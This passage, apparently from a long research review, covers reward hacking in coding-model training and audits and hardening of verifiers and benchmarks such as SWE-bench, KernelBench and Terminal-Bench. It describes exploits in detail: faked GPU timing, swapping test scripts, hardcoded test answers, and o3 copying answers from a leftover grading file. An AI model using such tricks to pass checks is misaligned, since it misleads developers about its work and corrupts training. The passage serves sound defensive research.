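| About a third, in whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| About a third, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes | near zero |

Each range covers three seeds, and the last method worked in all three. It needed about half as many strong checks as the random methods because there were fewer passes to check as the hacking stopped. On new problems, the model trained with randomly chosen groups hacked 49% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for the model trained with the targeted checks.

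The order matters because GRPO favours a program more strongly when few others in its group succeed. For a hack in a group of 16 attempts of which k pass, the size of the effect is

√( 15 × (16 − k) / (16 × k) )

This gives 3.75 if the hack is the only attempt that passes and 0.56 if 12 attempts pass, so catching the hack prevents nearly seven times as much reinforcement in the first case.

The size of the penalty mattered just as much. In this environment a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group contains four uncaught hacks and twelve failures, the average reward is 1.25 and each hack is 2.25 above it. If all four hacks are caught and earn the same 0.5 as the failures, every reward in the group is equal, and training neither favours nor discourages any of the responses. Li and colleagues instead gave a caught hack −2.5. The average then becomes −0.25 and each hack is 2.25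 below it, so training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it if the hacks had gone uncaught.

With the ordinary failure reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left the model hacking 46% of the time. With the penalty, the same checks cut hacking to 0.04%. Even a strong check on every pass, with no penalty, left hacking at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs. Repairing a verifier during training removes the reward for hacks, but a model that has already learned to hack may be slow to stop.

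The method failed when it checked too few passes. Checking a tenth of them left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while checking a fifth brought it below 0.3%. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in Countdown-Code. Targeted checks on 28% of the passes reduced hacking to 0.08%, compared with 50% for checks on random groups. The model also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new puzzles. In three seeds, its accuracy stayed within about two points of a model trained with the strong check on every pass.

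These experiments covered only 40 steps, so hacking might return in longer training. They also assumed that the strong check makes no mistakes. In the LeetCode environment, this check was a test suite, so a buggy program that passed it would have counted as correct. Li and colleagues expect that a strong check with blind spots would push a model towards those blind spots.

### Models that were slow to hack

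Some models hardly learn to hack even when they can. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce the behaviour on purpose to test ways of detecting it. The researchers wrote about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, and used a secure verifier to measure how often a model exploited the weak one. They put hints about the weakness into the problem descriptions.

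They trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of weaknesses and different training settings. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt instructed the model to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed, much like the false positives in Zhang's experiment.

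EleutherAI then trained several models to imitate 371 examples of hacking, covering 13 kinds of weakness, and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for hacks, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%.

Qwen 3 models can still learn to hack, since Qwen3-4B learned to replace its checker in the LeetCode environment within 80 steps. That hack may have been easier to find by chance than most of EleutherAI's. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both reliably learned to hack, then hacked in new environments with a different structure. They are far larger than the Qwen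 models that EleutherAI trained by reinforcement learning, so the difference in results could come from model size, model family or the environments.

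## Audits of the test suites used for training

Tasks taken from real software projects, unlike those in MBPP, usually have only one test suite. To find out what the suite misses, an auditor has to write wrong solutions and see which ones pass. Rajan (third version, November 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers vetted in 2024, and also checked recorded attempts that developers had used for training.

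### Running each patch beside the reference solution

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django, and dropped one whose reference solution didn't pass. A language model acting as the attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the answer it must not give. It wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran SWE-bench's own grading on the patches rated at least 7 out of 10.

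Some of the patches that pass may be correct fixes, so the audit compares each one with the reference solution. A text comparison finds direct copies. For the rest, another model writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of those inputs the issue describes. The program runs on both versions of the code, and if any result differs, the task counts as hackable. This comparison comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which introduced an automatic way to expose differences in behaviour between two patches.

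With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of the 14, the only passing patches were the reference solution itself, which left 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). The audit's first version did not compare patches with the reference solution and reported 28.6%.

Some of the 11 are clear-cut, such as a patch that behaves correctly only while one of two particular tests is running. Others are debatable. For example, one issue was about an empty list, and the patch handled only empty lists, while the reference solution handled any empty collection.

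### The attacker changes the rate

Rajan repeated the attack on the same tests three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it any of the reference solution.

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differed from the reference on any input | Tasks where it differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
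| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

A hackability rate depends on the tests, the attacker, and the number of attack runs. Each of the stronger attacker's three runs found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run.

The counting rule affects the measured rate almost as much as the attacker does. A patch that differs from the reference solution may be a valid alternative, particularly if it differs only on inputs that the issue never mentions. The right-hand column excludes those cases, and its rates are less than half as high. A person read the Claude Sonnet 4 patches and judged that eight tasks (16.3%) had a real hack, but nobody read the stronger model's patches.

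When the attacker could not see the reference solution, it often wrote that solution itself, in 28 of its 91 passing patches, compared with 6 of 141 when it was shown the solution to avoid. If a bug has a short fix, the easiest patch that passes the tests may be that fix. The model may also have remembered some of the answers. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could each reproduce the reference fix for a task in this sample.

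The attacker saw the tests in every run, whereas developers usually hide them from a model in training, but such a model may make far more than three attempts at a task. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if they were a random sample, the 22.4% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests inflate benchmark scores. The stronger attacker hacked 28 tasks in its first run. Across 134 public submissions, models passed these tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap exists because hackable tasks tend to be easier to pass. The attacker passed only 32 tasks in that run, counting honest fixes, and 28 of those were the hacked tasks. After pooling the three runs, Rajan found a modest extra effect that chance alone would produce about 1.4%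 of the time.

### Wrong fixes in training data

The attacks show which wrong patches the tests would accept, while recorded attempts show which ones they accepted from a model that was trying to solve the task. The SWE-smith project, which creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into working software, released 5,016 passing attempts that it had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B.

Rajan compared one attempt per task with the reference solution across 12 software projects and got a usable result for 873 attempts. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified 60 of the 169 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, for example because the output was in a different order, and 18 as unclear.

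A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either one is enough. This range covers only disagreement between two models from the same company, and no person labelled any of the cases. The reviewers also saw only patches that the comparison had flagged, so they could not catch wrong fixes that it had missed.

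Among the wrong fixes, one made a login service stop requiring a secure connection, and another left a component loading only 400 of the 589 modules it should have. In 15 of the harmless cases, the attempt followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did, so a stricter test suite built around the reference might have rejected it.

Other training sets have lower rates. The rate was 5.4% (26 of 485 attempts) for R2E-Gym, a set of tasks built from real project changes, and 2.3% (9 of 384) for NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Rajan regards the 2.3% as a lower bound because the checks were brief. In two of those nine cases, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same upstream change, so a patch that did nothing to address the issue earned the reward.

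All these rates are higher than the 1.2% hack rate in the Countdown-Code record, but they are only loosely comparable. Many of these wrong fixes look like honest but incomplete repairs, and Rajan did not measure their effect on training.

### Most new tests fail on the correct solution

An auditor who finds a wrong patch that passes the test suite can add a test that rejects it, but the new test may also reject correct solutions. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such tests for 11 tasks, eight of which were hackable, and ran each test on the reference solution before using it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution, which is known to be correct.

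Inspecting six tests that failed this way, from a run without the check, revealed ordinary programming mistakes. One passed the same argument to a function twice. Another expected a Django function that encodes special characters to decode them.

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a new test blocks a particular exploit. Rajan checked these verdicts by running each test on both the reference solution and the exploit. In 61 cases with a clear result, the model had judged that the test blocked the exploit, and it was right in 31. In 14 of the other cases, the test failed on the reference solution, and in the remaining 16 it passed on both versions, so it did not block the exploit. Discarding tests that fail on the reference solution raised the model's success rate to 26 out of 42.

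The errors add up, because a task is repaired only when the new tests block every exploit. In the run without the reference check, the judge reported seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. The audit's first version had relied on the judge and reported nine of 11 repaired. A bug had also made some repair runs target the wrong exploits without raising an error.

Requiring every new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch worked much better. Rajan later found 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data and obtained such a test for 290 of them. Each test has been checked on only two programs, so it may still reject another correct one.

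### After 404 hours of human repair

SWE-Bench Pro was designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version, which they describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

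| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

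Most of this work helped correct solutions that the old version would have failed. The engineers rewrote instructions to match the tests, but they did not write new tests, and with one exception they discarded the tasks whose tests were too weak. For each repaired instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed. This check shows whether the instructions are sufficient, but it cannot reveal a weak test suite, because a competent engineer's solution will pass a weak suite too.

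Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model tried each task twice, once with only the information that a coding agent would see and once with the tests as well. It hacked 23 tasks. In one, its patch answered database queries from a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. In another, a security option that should have rejected untrusted arguments rejected only the two that the tests tried. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify, so 23% is a lower bound for this attacker.

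The same attack worked on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Tests written to judge solutions may be harder to cheat than tests inherited from a software project, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Tests can be loose even when attackers find few exploits. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models submit scientific results instead of code changes, a more persistent attacker with up to an hour per attempt passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks, for example by scaling numbers or replacing them with missing values. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value.

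### Tests that reject correct work

While these attacks look for false positives, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked mainly for tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the task description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and a further 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

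One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints, labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import `get_annotation`, a helper function the original developers wrote, but the issue never mentions that name, so a solution that reads type hints correctly fails if its helper has a different name. In another task, the project's change fixed three problems in a mathematical function and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

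The 59.4% rate applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely. If the other 362 tasks had no such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would still be about 16%. The flawed tasks had passed an earlier review in which three experts examined each candidate task.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for their accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Some of their objections concerned code quality, so this standard is stricter than correctness. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That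 sample is small, and the review would miss an overly strict test, such as one that demands a particular function name, if every patch the test rejected also had a real bug.

Overly strict tests can also encourage reward hacking. If a test suite accepts only one name and the task doesn't state it, the surest way to pass is to know the reference solution already. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. In training, a test like this would reward memorised or leaked answers but not original solutions that work.

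### Fixing one error can cause the other

*TestJack*, an audit of benchmark results by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a test suite that was too weak. One SWE-Bench Pro task concerns Open Library, a website where readers can attach notes to books. When the site moves notes from one record to another, some may conflict with notes already there. The software should keep the conflicting notes, move the rest and report how many failed to move. The test used a single note, which conflicted. GPT-5.6 wrote a patch that abandoned the whole move whenever it met a conflict and always reported one failure, and the patch passed.

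The remedy is to add one test with two conflicts and another with a conflict and a note that can move. Both tests follow from the instructions, and the reference solution passes them. Yao and colleagues point out that the task's wording could suggest abandoning the whole move, so the fixed count of one does not by itself prove that the model was gaming the test.

A seemingly similar added test would have been a mistake in Updo, a tool that checks whether websites are working. The task was to report that a site has recovered after a set number of successful checks. The new test set that number to two and then looked at the success counter in the recovery report. The reference solution resets the counter before writing the report, so it gives 0, while all seven passing attempts gave 2. The instructions do not specify when the counter should reset, and either answer is reasonable. The test would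 have rejected seven correct programs, even though the reference solution passes it and every attempt fails it, as would happen with a good test for a common bug.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors on a larger scale. They asked coding agents to write test suites for 619 tasks, then ran the suites on a total of 82,579 patches from earlier agents. They removed tasks whose official tests seemed unsound and counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests for its task.

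| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

Suppose a model in training makes 100 attempts at a task and 20 are correct. A suite with the GPT-5.6 rates would reward about 10 correct attempts and up to 9 wrong ones. A suite with the Claude Opus 4.8 rates would reward about 15 correct attempts and up to 21 wrong ones. The stricter GPT-5.6 suite would reward fewer wrong attempts, but training would also push the model away from half of its correct solutions.

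GPT-5.6 had the best overall record, but only 9.21% of its test suites accepted the reference solution and every correct patch while rejecting every wrong one. By contrast, 59.29% passed the usual check, which requires a suite to fail on the original buggy code and pass on the reference solution.

A suite for an issue in the web server Caddy accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one. The issue concerned a setting that lists several network addresses. The suite accepted the wrong patch because it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It rejected the correct patch because it required an error message when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. The issue does not mention the order of the addresses, so the official tests may be too strict on this point.

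Running more of a project's existing tests, rather than writing new ones, can catch some mistakes that the graded tests miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* reports that 7.8% of the patches it examined counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified but failed the developers' own test suite. In a task for the music server Navidrome, GPT-5.6 wrote code that stored image locations in a database column it had never created. The one graded test didn't use the database, but Yao and colleagues found that tests already in the project would have caught the mistake.

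But large test suites can also reject correct patches. Dan and colleagues had to stop running the whole project's tests for many SWE-Bench Pro tasks because the runs ran out of memory or time. They also discarded 16 tasks in which an unrelated or unreliable test could fail a correct patch.

### Why the audits' counts differ

Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each attempt, a model broke the instructions into separate requirements, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it. A second model then discarded tests for anything the instructions did not ask for. Yao and colleagues blamed the instructions when a requirement was only implied and most models had overlooked it, as with Updo's counter. They still found that 34.4% of the passing attempts violated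 a requirement.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts refuted by Yao and colleagues | Tasks hacked in Rajan's audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 22.4% to 57.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% (original version) | 23% (version 2) |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% (version 1.0) | 8.0% (version 1.1) |

The left column gives the share of passing attempts that were wrong, and the right column gives the share of tasks where a deliberate attacker could pass with a wrong patch. On SWE-bench Verified, cheating is often possible, but when models try to solve the task, their passing patches are mostly correct. DeepSWE shows the reverse pattern. One likely reason is that its tasks have long lists of requirements, which make it hard to fake a passing solution but easy to miss a requirement in an honest attempt.

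Rajan also checked passing attempts on DeepSWE, which allows a closer comparison, and judged 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) to be wrong. The models and benchmark version were different, and Rajan left out tasks that already had a fix, but these differences probably do not explain most of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5%. In Rajan's sample, 542 attempts (40%) differed from the reference solution on something the instructions state, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues refuted. Rajan and Yao's team judged such attempts differently.

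Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two models independently called it wrong and a stricter review confirmed it. The two models agreed on 47 patches, of which the review confirmed 12, cleared 20 and left 15 undecided. Rajan did not count the undecided patches. Yao and colleagues needed only one test that survived review to count a patch as wrong, and that test could concern an implied requirement. Rajan's lower figure is therefore a minimum, while Yao and colleagues' higher figure may include attempts that interpreted the instructions differently from the reference solution. Models made the judgments in both audits, so human review of a sample would be needed to narrow the range.

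Yao and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer audits and resembles adding tests to a suite. They audited a few attempts at each task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, without reviewing each new failure. On three benchmarks, this method refuted 1,863 attempts, but the full audit refuted only about half of those. The full audit refuted 1,265 attempts in total. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

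Tests written before anyone had seen an attempt missed most of the attempts that the full audit refuted. A model that studied only the instructions, the existing tests and the reference solution wrote tests that caught 13.4% of them. SWE-ABS, an earlier tool for strengthening test suites in advance, caught 9.9%.

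## Attacking and repairing environments before use

A developer can have a model attack a verifier to find wrong solutions it accepts, then change the verifier to reject them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this with language models acting as hacker, fixer and solver. Xiaomi also used an attacker agent before training.

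They first audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task without doing the work. The models were not allowed to read the verifiers, and they hacked 323 tasks (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). This appears to be the same audit, since the models and the number of successful attempts match, so the exact rate is unclear.

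Many tasks had several weaknesses. One required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display, and by replacing the tool that lists resolutions. Blocking one of these methods leaves the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the attack after every repair.

### One round of the loop

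1. The hacker tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and each new attempt can draw on notes about the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it. If the fixer thinks the attempt was actually honest, it can leave the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

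The next round starts from the repaired verifier, and the loop runs for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code during the loop, which gives it an advantage over the models the repairs are meant to stop. Fixers working on different tasks can also share patches.

### Timing a program from the inside

Zhong and colleagues repaired two benchmarks, one of which was KernelBench. Each task is to write a program for a graphics processor (GPU) that produces the same output as a reference program but runs faster. The score is the speedup, the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

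The original verifier ran the candidate in the same process as the clock, so the candidate shared memory with the timing code and could alter it. The candidate could also do its work where the clock didn't record it. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the candidate takes 20, the true speedup is 0.5. But if the clock records only 0.1 milliseconds for the candidate, the verifier reports a speedup of 100.

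This happened in real training. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes training a model to write such programs, reports that 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited the timing flaw. *Kevin* (2025) describes another flaw in the same benchmark. The verifier ran the reference first, so a candidate that computed only part of the answer could pass by reusing memory that still held the reference's output. Kevin's developers fixed this by running the candidate first.

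These programs overfitted to the measuring process, much as Thompson's circuit came to depend on one particular chip. Testing the output on more inputs would not have exposed a false clock reading, and neither would repeating the measurement, because every repetition used the same clock.

A hacker that could read the verifier slowed down the reference program and so earned a reported speedup of 93,862. None of 49 attempts on the same task without access to the code slowed down the reference.

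Protecting the clock prevents only some exploits. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark of GPU programs, checks flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions as exploits. The most common exploit, found in 6.4% of submissions, was to use less numerical precision than the task required while still passing the correctness check. Another 3.3% tampered with the timing functions, 2.5% hid work from the clock, and 1.6% stored correct answers and replayed them during timing.

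### Why the loop needs a solver

To save computing time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver model. One patch blocked a standard function for compiling custom GPU code, even though the task instructions recommend using it. The reference solution never calls that function, so it still passed and the loop kept the patch.

The final verifier stopped every test attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. It accepted the reference solution but rejected other correct ones, whereas Rajan found that most repair tests written by a model failed on the reference solution itself.

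In one round, a fixer happened to try its own honest solution, saw it fail, and relaxed the patch, but later rounds brought back the stricter version from the shared patches. After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still stopped every test attack.

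A solver model catches such mistakes earlier, but it approves a patch if it solves the task just once. With Gemini 3 Flash as the solver on Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients with a reference. The test stopped attackers from faking the result but also rejected honest solutions that changed the formula being optimised.

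### One shared checker or many separate ones

To test the repaired verifiers, Zhong and colleagues collected attacks that others had published and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. The attacks' success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks.

The 100 KernelBench tasks used in the loop share one verifier, which compiles the program, compares its output with the reference, and times it. A repair found on one task therefore protects all the others. The final verifier for the first task contained code from fixers working on 13 other tasks, but none from fixers working on the first task. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, so fixers could share only repairs to the common set-up.

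The eight published attacks on Terminal-Bench targeted the tools around the tests, such as the shell and programming language that run them. The agent worked in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the verifier, so it could tamper with these tools before the tests started. The most successful attack left a program running that replaced the test script when the script arrived. This attack worked 87% of the time before the repairs and 73% afterwards.

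The KernelBench result comes from a single task. The researchers also collected the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the verifier. This is reasonable for attackers that get no feedback, but a model in training gets a reward after every attempt and can adapt.

Some tasks need a different environment, not better tests. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

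### Moving the checker out of reach

In the October follow-up, Zeng and colleagues separated the agent from the verifier before starting the loop. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the output files on a specified list into a fresh sandbox, where the verifier grades them. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds, and the fixer can change both the list and the tests.

Each patch must also pass stricter checks. A reviewer model rejects patches that weaken the tests or change the task. The new verifier must accept every saved honest solution, and a solver with no hints must then complete the task from scratch. In a task to build an image classifier, one patched verifier accepted all 11 saved solutions, but the solver's program needed a file that the patch had removed from the list. The fixer restored the file and kept the new tests.

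The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks after a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had repaired the tasks.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks using published methods | Attacks without access to the checker's code | Attacks with access to the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
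| Repair loop only | 91.2% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Separate sandbox and repair loop | 91.2% | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published attacks, which relied on tampering with the checker's surroundings. The repair loop alone did little against them. Each defence cut the success rate by more than half for attackers that had to find their own method without reading the checker, and the two worked much better together. Neither helped much on its own against an attacker that could read the checker, probably because such an attacker could find a method the defence didn't block.

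The loop's repairs include more than added tests. Attackers that could read the checker succeeded 63.1% of the time against the full method, and 86.6% of the time when Zeng and colleagues kept the sandbox but did not let the fixer change the list of files. Dropping all three checks on patches reduced the attackers' success rate to 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2%.

KernelBench needs an extra safeguard because its verifier has to run the submitted program to time it, so Zeng and colleagues measured GPU time from outside the program's process. Before the loop had made any repairs, separation and external timing together cut the success rate of Opus 5's attacks from 93% to 3% when the model had no access to the checker.

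Attacks on the measurements continued during the loop. In a task about averaging a large array, a program gave correct answers during the correctness check and then returned zeros while being timed. The fixer then checked every timed output. The next program computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new inputs for each run. Opus 5 later beat the final version by doing the calculation on the CPU, whose time the GPU measurement did not include.

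*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this kind of gap by running each program inside a complete AI system. Separate processes measure the whole system's speed and accuracy. Work that a program hides elsewhere still slows the system down, and reused or incomplete outputs make its results less accurate.

### What isolation leaves open

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much several isolation measures would help if a developer used only one of them. They examined 419 instances of reward hacking across 178 versions of tasks and worked out which ones each measure would have made impossible. A separate environment for the verifier removed 82% to 95% of the exposed tasks in each of four categories:

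- reading hidden material;
- changing files that belong to the verifier;
- passing extra files to it;
- controlling where the score comes from.

No isolation measure removed weaknesses that came from checking the wrong thing or treating a crash as a pass. Blocking the network removed only 2% of the hacks, because most used something already inside the environment. Isolation therefore looks weak as a general defence, although the 2% figure depends on which benchmarks were sampled and doesn't account for an agent that finds another route when one is closed.

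Two hacks got past a separate verifier. In one, the agent's mathematical proof included a setting that disabled part of the proof checker. In the other, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public site and submitted them in the required format. A sealed environment could have prevented the second hack but not the first.

The order of repairs may matter too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, attacked ten benchmarks, patched them, and attacked them again. The patches stopped almost all the original attacks, but new attacks succeeded on many of the same tasks. The hackable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The patches were easy to bypass when the agent and the checker shared a process.

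Three rounds of repair brought the hackable share below 10% on those four benchmarks, and to zero on two. Wang and colleagues chose the four because the first patch had worked well on them, so the result does not show that repeated patching can fix a badly isolated benchmark.

An added check can still fix a problem that isolation would not. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that filled its outputs with increasingly complex code during reinforcement learning, which led the language-model judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

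### Models that were not told to hack

The attack success rates above come from models that were told to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models ordinary instructions for tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and recorded any shortcuts they took. OpenAI's o3 was asked to search a large log for certain records, but copied the answers from a file that the grading system had left nearby. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the task honestly.

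Across all models and tasks, four defences together reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. Thaman also tested each defence separately:

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict parsing | 3.8% |
| Unneeded files removed from the workspace | 4.1% |
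| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The isolation measures helped slightly more than the added checks, but the differences are small, and the first defence combines isolation with stricter checking. If each defence removed the same proportion of exploits in combination as it did alone, the four together would leave about 1.3%. They left 0.8%, which suggests that they mostly block different exploits.

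The experiment tested models that were already trained, the newest of them about a year old, so it does not show what a current model would learn from training in the hardened environments. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman's automatic rules may also have missed unfamiliar exploits.

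### Repairs by weaker models

A developer can only attack an environment with models that already exist, but may later use it to train a stronger one. On KernelBench, repairs by a weaker model held up well against stronger ones. In the June study, Gemini 3 Flash both attacked and repaired the environments. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks that used no published methods fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

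Letting the weaker attacker in the loop read the verifier's code seems important. In the October study, Opus 5, attacking without access to that code, succeeded in 12.1% of its attacks after the full loop, compared with 25.8% after a loop in which the weaker attacker could not read the code either.

The 12.1% average comes entirely from 18 of the 102 tasks. Opus 5 hacked each of these 18 at least once in three attempts, and its attacks on them succeeded about 69% of the time. A model that makes many attempts at one of these tasks in training could easily find a hack and be rewarded for it repeatedly.

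The repairs were much less effective against attackers that could read the checker. With that access, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Later rounds helped less than earlier ones. The process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, so a developer could afford to continue, perhaps with a stronger attacker.

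Results were also worse on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks for training agents. After separation and repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35% of its attacks without reading the checker, down from 90%. The loop's "robust" label means only that its own hacker failed three times in a row on a task.

Neither team trained a model in the repaired environments. Their October Terminal-Bench comparison used only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and hack, so its percentages may not apply to harder tasks. On those, a weaker model may be unable to find an attack or confirm that an honest solution still passes.

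## Developers' reports from large sealed training runs

Several developers have trained coding models in at least partly sealed environments and described what the models did there. They focused mostly on preventing solution leakage, which is hard to avoid when tasks come from public software projects, because the solutions are already public.

### How a published fix reaches the model

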